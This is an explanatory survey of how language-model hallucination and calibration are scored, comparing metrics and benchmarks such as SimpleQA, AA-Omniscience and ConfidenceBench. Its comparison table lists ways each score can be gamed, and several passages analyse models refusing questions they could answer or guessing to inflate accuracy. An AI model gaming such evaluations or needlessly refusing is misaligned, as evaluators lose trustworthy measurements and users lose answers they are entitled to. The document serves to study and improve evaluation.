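With a penalty of 1, Model F scores highest at 70% coverage, with 380 points on the 1,000 questions. With a penalty of 3, its best coverage is 40%, which gives 240 points, compared with only 60 at 70%. The same curve gives the results for every penalty, as long as the model would actually abstain when its confidence is low. Testing the model under an open rubric can show whether it does, without any confidence figures. OpenAI calls the ability to follow the rubric's thresholds "behavioral calibration".

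Yona and colleagues recommend a similar measure, a curve that plots the share of right answers kept against the error rate. They argue that ECE averages over all the answers and that AUROC doesn't show how many right answers are lost in reaching a particular error rate. They also want researchers to compare methods at the same error rate, because anyone can reduce errors by making a model refuse more often. A better method should keep more right answers at that rate.

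Models A and B can't drop their worst answers first, so each has a single point instead of a curve, at 100% coverage and 75% risk. Model C, which abstains on everything it doesn't know, also has one point, at 25% coverage and no risk. The curve therefore distinguishes C from the other two but not A from B, because, like AUROC, it uses only the order of the confidence figures, which B's excessive confidence does not change.

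### Accuracy distorts comparisons between models

Researchers often compare the ECE or Brier scores of two models and conclude that one is the better judge of its own answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more accurate model can score better simply by making fewer mistakes. Two models that report 90% confidence on every answer assign confidence in the same way. But if one is right 40% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.50 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.17.

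The formal argument rests on an assumption. Two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers and the same distribution on their wrong ones, and differ only in accuracy, *a*. If the average squared error is *R* on right answers and *W* on wrong ones, the Brier score is

*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*,

a straight line in *a*. Overconfident models usually have a larger *W* than *R*, so greater accuracy lowers the score. For ECE, Yang and colleagues add the condition that both models are overconfident in every bin that contains answers. The difference between their ECEs is then

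(difference in accuracy) × (1 − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀),

where *μ*₁ is the average confidence on right answers and *μ*₀ the average on wrong ones. With averages of 90% and 80%, a gap of 30 points in accuracy produces a gap of 27 points in ECE. AUROC would be identical for the two models, since it compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. Yang and colleagues offer the assumption as an illustration and do not claim that real models differ only in accuracy.

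They propose three corrections:

- **Matching questions.** The evaluator uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their experiments this kept between 55% and 93% of the questions.
- **Reweighting.** The evaluator keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts, so that the more accurate model has the same weighted accuracy as the other. To bring a model from accuracy *a* down to *t*, each right answer gets the weight *t*/*a* and each wrong one the weight (1 − *t*)/(1 − *a*).
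- **Shared answers.** Both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of one from each model. This can also reveal a model that favours its own answer over a better one.

Yang and colleagues tested eight pairs of open models or settings on five benchmarks. Some pairs compared a small model with a large one, and others compared the same model with more and less reasoning. Three of the results for size, with the confidence that the models stated, illustrate what reweighting can do:

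| Benchmark and models | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 41.4%, 71.7% | 32.8, 20.6 | 32.8, 40.0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 59.9%, 79.1% | 29.9, 18.9 | 29.9, 29.5 |
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 18.7%, 39.9% | 63.7, 45.5 | 63.7, 50.4 |

ECE here is in percentage points. The larger Qwen model loses its lead, while the larger Llama model keeps most of its lead on science questions but almost none of its lead on trivia questions. Across both scores, all three corrections and three ways of obtaining confidence, the ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons. Many of these reversals are uncertain, since only 122 persisted in at least 95% of random resamplings of the questions. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other.

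The corrections can rank a perfectly calibrated model below a miscalibrated one. If one model reports 80% confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time, and another reports 60% and is right 50% of the time, their ECEs are 0 and 0.10. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 50% leaves its confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises to 0.30. Reweighting assumes that a model would have kept the same pattern of confidence on right and wrong answers if its accuracy had been lower, but a well-calibrated model facing harder questions would have reported less confidence.

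A reversal therefore shows that the ranking depends on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the original winner is worse at assessing its answers. Raw ECE correctly describes how far a user can take a model's confidence at face value on that set of questions, but it is weak evidence that one model recognizes its own limits better than another, especially when their accuracies differ by more than 10 points.

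### Scoring the whole spread of probability

The scores so far mostly use one confidence figure per answer. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses the probability of every option, including an added option for "I don't know". In its default form, the distributional correctness score (DCS) is

DCS = (*p* of right option − *p* of all wrong options) × (1 − *p* of "I don't know").

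The score runs from −1, when all the probability is on wrong options, to +1, when it is all on the right one. Putting all the probability on "I don't know" scores 0. Evaluators can give the right and wrong options different weights, *l*c and *l*w. With these weights, if a model puts no probability on "I don't know", committing to an answer has a positive expected score only if the answer's chance of being right exceeds *l*w/(*l*c + *l*w). This is the same threshold as for an error penalty of *l*w/*l*c.

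Burns objects that threshold scoring treats all answers on the same side of the threshold alike. For example, two models might each put 40% on the right option, making it their top choice. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both earn a full point under accuracy or the net score, but their DCS values are −0.19 and +0.12. The second model scores higher because it puts much of its doubt on "I don't know". A lucky guess with 26% on the right option, 73% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know" has a DCS of −0.47.

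These distinctions disappear for Models A and B. Model A puts 25% on each option and scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on every question. Model B scores +0.90 on each question it gets right. If it spreads its leftover 5% evenly over the other three options, it scores about −0.97 on each question it gets wrong, so its average is also −0.5. Model C scores +0.25. The net score gives the same three values. When a model puts no probability on "I don't know", the formula is linear in the probabilities, so B's large gains and losses average out to A's score. They would not under the Brier score, which uses squares.

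Burns deliberately did not make DCS a proper score, arguing that a factual question has a fixed answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. But a model's 70% reports are calibrated if about 70% of the answers given with that confidence are right, even though each question has a fixed answer.

Reporting honest probabilities does not always maximise a model's expected DCS. If a model's favourite option has probability *q* of being right and the model puts probability *d* on "I don't know", the highest expected score it can get is (1 − *d*)² × (2*q* − 1). This is greatest at *d* = 0, with all the probability on the favourite, when *q* is above one half, and at *d* = 1 when *q* is below one half. A model trained to maximise DCS would therefore follow the same threshold rule as under the net score, reporting either complete certainty or complete ignorance and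 losing the gradations that DCS was meant to capture.

Burns computed DCS for six fairly small models on twelve benchmarks. Every model scored below zero on six of the benchmarks, and the highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, for a model that was 67.8% accurate on it. The negative scores, which Burns takes as evidence of a strong tendency to hallucinate, partly reflect the number of answer options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* options, with none on "I don't know", scores (2 − *k*)/*k*, which is 0 for two options, −0.5 for four and −0.8 for ten. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, all the models scored below zero, but even the lowest score, −0.615, was better than the −0.8 of an even spread.

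DCS is also difficult to compute. The evaluator needs the model's probability for every option, which rules out models whose developers don't release these probabilities. The evaluator also has to add an "I don't know" option to each question. Burns matched the added option to the others in format and length and adjusted the probabilities for length, but some models still got an accuracy of exactly 0% on certain benchmarks. Burns attributes this to the models' failure to follow the slightly altered format. DCS is even harder to compute for open-ended questions, because there is no complete list of possible answers.

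### The scores compared

Unlike scores that count abstentions, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are computed only on the questions a model answers, so they don't measure how much of the test it left unanswered. If Model C gives 250 answers, all correct and all with 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score are both 0. They would still be 0 if it answered one question correctly with the same confidence and abstained on the other 999.

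The table uses the same assumption about Model C's confidence and excludes the model's abstentions from the scores that cannot use them. The net score uses a penalty of 1.

| Score | Input needed | Values for A, B and C | Which models it separates | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | −0.50, −0.50, +0.25 | C from A and B | Guess whenever the chance of being right is just over 50% |
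| ECE | Confidence and correctness of each answer | 0, 0.70, 0 | B from A and C | Report overall accuracy on every answer |
| RMS calibration error | Same as ECE | 0, 0.70, 0 | B from A and C | Same as ECE |
| Reweighted ECE | Same as ECE, for both models in a comparison | 0, 0.70, undefined (C has no wrong answers) | A from B | Report the target accuracy on every answer |
| Brier score | Confidence and correctness of each answer | 0.1875, 0.6775, 0 | All three, but ignores C's abstentions | Answer only the surest questions, or give false answers with 0% confidence |
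| AUROC | Order of answers by confidence, and their correctness | 0.5, 0.5, undefined (C has no wrong answers) | None | Give false answers to hard questions with 0% confidence |
| Risk-coverage curve | Order of answers by confidence, their correctness and the number of questions | 75% risk at full coverage for A and B; no risk at 25% coverage for C | C from A and B | Publish only the most flattering point |
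| DCS | Probability of every option and of "I don't know" | −0.50, −0.50, +0.25 | C from A and B | Put all the probability on the favourite if it is over 50% likely to be right, and otherwise on "I don't know" |

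## Benchmarks that count refusals separately

Some benchmarks of factual knowledge now publish separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, or enough figures to calculate them. Their results show how much accuracy leaves out for real models.

### SimpleQA

Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They selected the questions to be hard for GPT-4, a leading model at the time. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

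OpenAI used SimpleQA to compare two of its small 2025 models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Attempted accuracy | 24% | 46% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores 24% and the newer model 22%, but o4-mini answers 75% of questions incorrectly, compared with 26% for the newer model. With a penalty of *L* for each error, their scores are 24 − 75*L* and 22 − 26*L*, which are equal when *L* is 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who considers a wrong answer at least a twentieth as bad as a right answer is good should therefore prefer the newer model.

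Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. If both models knew the same facts, about 4% of those extra answers were right. This is a rough estimate because the models differ, but it suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It still answered too many questions for a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. When it answered, it was wrong slightly more often than right, so its net score was below the 0 it would have got by declining every question.

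Wei and colleagues also used an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. It gives o4-mini 24 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 30, the same order as the net score. But the F-score does little to discourage guessing on a hard test. One more answer raises it on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 30% gains by answering at 16% confidence. Harder questions reduce the F-score and therefore lower this threshold.

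SimpleQA is no longer hard for models that can search the web. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% with web search. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's items contain errors, so a better model would have almost no room to score higher.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, released a larger benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python programming. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The company also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult, so this is a filtered adversarial test.

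Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to give only the answer, and that saying they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. It doesn't state the size of the penalty, so it is not a full open rubric. Under Artificial Analysis's scoring, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, but one that took the instruction to require near certainty would abstain far more often and lose points.

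A second model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response saying that the model isn't certain without checking a reliable source counts as not attempted.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

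net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of 1, with partial answers scoring zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

At launch, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had one of 64%, which works out to about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5's net score was therefore about −10, while Grok 4's was just above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, despite a lower accuracy of 36%.

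Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article announcing the benchmark, says this means all but three models are more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on difficult questions. That count depends heavily on how difficult the makers chose to make the questions. With easier questions, the same models would have scored well above zero without being any better at recognising what they don't know.

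Scores were also so low that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth with a score of 0, as Jackson and colleagues point out. No model came close to refusing everything, since each attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that refused everything would still score 0.

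### A change of leader in version 1.1

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46.

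Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, with 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54. Fable's net score of 46 means that it got 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%. If *A* is accuracy as a fraction,

0.54 = *A* − 0.11 × (1 − *A*),

which gives an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 4.6% of the questions. The published figures are rounded, so these estimates could be off by about half a point.

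| | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models score the same at a penalty of about 0.54, which by the threshold rule suits a user who wants an answer only if it is more than 35% likely to be right. Below that penalty, Fable is the better choice because its nine extra right answers per 100 questions outweigh its 17 extra errors. At a penalty of 3, Fable scores barely better than a model that answers nothing. The eight-point gap between the models at *L* = 1 is too large for the sample of questions to explain, since sampling adds an uncertainty of only one to two points to each score.

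Fable's instruction did not specify the penalty for an error. If the instruction had set it at three points, Fable might have refused more often and scored better at *L* = 3.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released shortly before Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because Carbon has the highest net score. Argon is not in the top three on net score, so its score is at most 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy therefore can't be much above 48%. It got no right answer on about half of the questions or more, nearly always because it refused or answered only in part. Argon could overtake Carbon only if the penalty were above 3.

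Tom's Hardware also takes the top score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. But of the answers the grader marked right or wrong, Carbon got about 93% right. It fell short of a perfect score mostly because of questions it didn't fully answer, which is a different shortcoming from unreliability.

Different models have led on accuracy and hallucination rate since the launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate then, at 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. Later in version 1, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

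### Hallucination rates with different denominators

People often read a hallucination rate as the share of a model's answers that are false. GPT-5's launch figures show that this can't be what Artificial Analysis measures, since an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% add up to more than 100%. The SimpleQA counts give three quite different rates for the same responses:

| Wrong answers divided by | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
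|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions the model answered | 76% | 54% |
| Questions it did not get right | 99% | 33% |

OpenAI uses the first of these and Artificial Analysis uses the last. The rate per answer matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a reply. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that rate is much higher than its 26%.

Artificial Analysis' rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and five wrong, and refuses 55. Its rate is 5/60, or about 8%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it refused, it gets 70 right and still five wrong, but its rate doubles to 5/30, or about 17%. Part of the difference between Argon's 4% and Carbon's 11% may come from this effect, because Carbon answers more questions correctly. By the estimates above, Carbon makes four or five errors per 100 questions and Argon makes between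 about two and four.

Hallucination rates measured on different questions aren't comparable, even when they are defined the same way. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate given for Astra was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% a few hours later, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate must have been at least 13%, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists three other models with the lowest rates, the third at 13%. Both companies may have measured correctly, since AA-Omniscience's questions were chosen for their difficulty and give a model more occasion to invent an answer than easier questions do.

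### Invented subjects and obscure ones

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for a name, a date or a number, so a grader can sort each response into a few categories. Longer replies are harder to sort, because a model may admit ignorance on one point and invent an answer on another. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL and two German research institutes, tests these longer replies. According to The Decoder, it has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, adds two follow-up questions to each.

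The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 53.8% without search, lower than Claude's, and 38.2% with search, higher than Claude's. These models date from around the end of 2025, and later ones may well do better.

Search helped most with finding sources that exist. On the research questions, the share of Claude's references that were wrong fell from 38.6% to 7%. Fan and colleagues also checked whether the cited sources supported the claims, and the rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a similar rate of wrong references (6.4%), but its cited sources did not support the content 51.6% of the time. A false claim with a genuine reference is hard for a user to catch, because checking that the source exists will not reveal the error.

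Hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared in later ones, because the models' earlier replies become part of their input. A test that asks each question once, such as AA-Omniscience, can't detect this.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about either invented subjects or real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. Models tended to abstain when the subject was invented, but made up answers far more often when it was real. The researchers suggest that the training text contains fragments about obscure subjects, enough to prompt an answer but too little to get it right. This is a plausible guess about the cause, but the experiment shows only the difference in behaviour.

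Invented names are an easy way to write unanswerable questions for adversarial tests. But a model that rejects a made-up chemical compound may still invent details about a real but little-known one, so a test with only made-up subjects will overstate how well the model recognises its own ignorance. People are also more likely to ask about obscure subjects than about ones that don't exist. Obscure subjects are harder to score, though, because refusal isn't always a good response, as it is for invented ones. The question has a right answer, which a model that refuses may have been able to give.

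HalluHard and AA-Omniscience also rank models differently by hallucination rate. On HalluHard, larger models within a family hallucinated less. Among Anthropic's models, from smallest to largest, Haiku had a rate of 79.5%, Sonnet 65.6% and Opus 60%. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model at 26%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were both at 48%. The tests used partly different versions of the models, but a likelier reason for the difference is that refusing helps Haiku much more when a question calls for a single fact than when a user wants a detailed reply with references.

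### Refusing questions the model could answer

A low hallucination rate can come from good judgement or from general reluctance to answer. Suppose Models G and H each get 40 of 100 questions right and five wrong, and refuse 55. Both have a net score of 35 and a hallucination rate of about 8%. If the evaluator reran the test and required both models to answer everything, G might get 33 of the 55 refused questions right and H only three. H would then have been right to refuse nearly all of them, while G would have withheld many useful answers. The evaluator can't tell the two models apart from the three counts in the original test.

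MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1 of AA-Omniscience. It gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it failed to get right. The model is very small, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size, so MiniCPM5-1B probably has few correct answers to give and refuses almost every question. That is honest and may suit a model that can pass questions to a search engine, but it doesn't make MiniCPM5-1B a good source of facts.

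Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate only partly solves the problem. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15 of the 100 points in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, with ten for accuracy and five for avoiding hallucination. A model that refused every question would earn five points, as many as one that answered everything and got half right.

This formula also has no fixed error penalty. A model with 80% accuracy on 3,000 questions has 600 responses that are not right, so turning one refusal into an error raises its hallucination rate by 1/600. At 20% accuracy, the rise is only 1/2,400. If a tenth of the responses that are not right are already errors, answering instead of refusing raises the weaker model's expected score when its chance of being right is above about 40%. For the stronger model, the threshold is about 77%. Artificial Analysis gives no reason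 for requiring more caution from more accurate models, and the effect may be unintended.

### Graders and missing confidence

Automatic graders decide which responses count as errors, and they can be wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three others they tried, and version 1.1 uses a GPT-5.6 model instead. The grading instructions they published cause some of the difficulty. These accept "100.2 million" as correct when the answer key gives "100 million", but call "28.1 million" only partially correct when the key gives "28". They also accept a height of 1.75 metres where the key gives 1.73, although another rule requires numbers to match to the last significant figure.

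Such cases matter more under a net score than under accuracy. Accuracy gives zero to both partial and wrong answers, so the grader's choice between those labels doesn't affect it. Under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the choice changes that response's score by 1. If a grader marked 2% of a model's responses as incorrect when they were partially correct, the net score would fall by two points, which is the gap between second and third place on version 1.1.

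The grader also has to decide what counts as a refusal. In one published example, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The model says it doesn't know but names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is correct, but under the grading instructions the response counts as not attempted, so the model receives neither a penalty for the wrong name nor credit for the right one. Answering only "Carl Ginet" would have earned a point, even if the model had picked the name by chance.

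Responses rarely show any doubt, as that example does, because the prompt asks for the answer alone. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions on version 1.1 incorrectly, and the published figures don't show whether it was 55% or 99% sure of those answers. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers at either level of confidence as hallucinations, although a larger stated penalty would discourage only the less confident ones.

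## How well language models' confidence tracks their correctness

To measure how sure a model was of its wrong answers, researchers need a confidence value for every answer, and that value depends on how they obtain it.

### Three ways to obtain confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

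*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ,

where each factor takes the question and the earlier tokens as given. A name of five tokens at 90% each therefore gets only 59%, while a one-token name at 90% keeps its 90%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers often take the *t*-th root of the product to allow for length, which restores the 90% here. Even then, the figure measures how likely the model is to write those particular words. A model that is certain about a country may still split its probability between "the Netherlands" and "Holland".

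Reading these probabilities requires no extra questions, but many companies don't release them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could get none from OpenAI's o3, and only those of the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o. They also had trouble with models that reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will almost certainly write "C" next, so that letter gets a probability close to 100% even if the reasoning was weak.

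The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds only a few words to each reply. But the number is text that the model has learned to write, and models round as people do. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the figures from chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a stated number depends both on whether the model has any internal sign of doubt and on whether it puts that doubt into words accurately.

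Evaluators can also ask the same question several times and treat the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one and still give only a rough estimate. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, that answer's share in ten samples will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. The evaluator must also group free-text answers by meaning. The method fails when the model repeats a false answer every time, because it assigns that answer 100% confidence.

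Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated numerical confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The stated confidence tended to be lower and usually had a smaller calibration error. Part of that advantage probably arose because the models had reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. The studies below all use stated numerical confidence.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions, which they keep private so that the answers don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds. The spatial questions include one about where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others ask for precise calculations, for specific words from well-known books, or for facts that the model has no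 way of knowing. Each model answered the full set three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer.

The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. The fourth column below gives the score each model would have got by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for accuracy *a*. The last column is the difference, which measures how much varying its confidence improved or worsened the model's score.

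| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. On the Brier score alone this is a weak claim. The two models tie at three decimal places, and their scores varied between runs by more than any difference that rounding could hide. The last column makes a better case. Claude's confidence improved its score by about twice as much as Gemini's did, and Gemini drew level by getting more questions right. Claude also had the lower expected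 calibration error (ECE), 0.069 against 0.086, although GPT-5 at its standard setting was marginally lower still, at 0.067.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a guesser who reports 25% every time. That baseline is too strict for a model that answers most questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 with an accuracy of 67%, but it would have scored a worse 0.220 by reporting 67% every time, so its confidence was informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scored no better than a constant figure would have. Flash-Lite nearly always reported either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was wrong so often at the high end that a constant figure would have been much more useful to users.

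The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The published accuracies for the four kinds of question (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The volunteer's position at the top of the last column is therefore only suggestive.

One of the unknowable questions asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On such questions the better models report about 25% confidence, correctly marking their answers as guesses, but they are right far more often than that. An unknowable fact can still be guessable because some colours are more common on kiosks and a question writer may leave clues in the options. The prompt probably contributes to the mismatch too, because it gives 25 as the number for a random guess. If a model is right 45% of the time and reports 25%, the mismatch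 adds only 0.04 to its Brier score on those questions.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, so models can't improve their results by declining hard questions. But most refusals were on questions about words in books, where models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, so its score partly reflects how it handles copyright.

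Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 also scored better at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its low one (0.141), but the high setting brought no further improvement (0.121). Some of the larger models' advantage comes from their higher accuracy, as one would expect from Yang and colleagues' work on calibration rankings.

### Hard questions and easy ones

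Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan before collecting data, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They report that the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Weighting each set by its number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72% but leaves the gap at nine points. The averages below, calculated from the results for each model, show how much that gap depends on the questions.

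| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 69% | 52% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval | Estimating a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |

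The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved at least 95% of the puzzles, and o3 was underconfident, reporting 82% confidence. The other seven solved only 37% on average but reported 78% confidence. These results cover only 86 puzzles, because the researchers removed any puzzle that at least one model had not answered in a usable form.

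In HaluEval, 52% of the supplied answers were true and the rest were deliberate fabrications. The models rated their confidence in each one. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it accepted nearly everything, while o3 averaged 54%. The prompt told the models that they had written the answers themselves, which may have inflated these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which chat-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

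LifeEval, devised by Michael and colleagues, varies the difficulty of a single task. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from United States life tables. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34%, while the real probability was 10%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the real probability was 92%.

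Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The average rise was 0.73 points for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models. However, some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. About 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific values from the tables. The general pattern held when Michael and colleagues excluded every reply with any sign of such use, but this left only 45 replies from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

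Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it this way: confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. An adversarial test is designed to lower accuracy, so it will usually make the same models look more overconfident than an ordinary test would.

Filtering exaggerates the effect further. Model F, introduced earlier, is perfectly calibrated over 1,000 questions and gets 370 wrong. If a test builder kept only those 370, Model F's average confidence on them would be 46% and its accuracy zero. It would look badly overconfident only because the test builder had selected its failures. Filtering has the same effect, to a lesser degree, on any later model that shares some weaknesses with the models used for filtering.

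### Humanity's Last Exam

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter, and they publish a root-mean-square calibration error, in percentage points, beside each model's accuracy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports 2.7% accuracy and an error of 89 for GPT-4o, and 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50 for GPT-5. In an August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, 26 of 33 entries had errors above 70. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows the standings in November 2026.

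| | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 25.3% | 54.8% |
| Calibration error of the most accurate model | 50 | 39 |
| Median calibration error of the ten most accurate models | 64.5 | 47 (nine with figures) |
| Lowest calibration error of any model | 34 | 20 |

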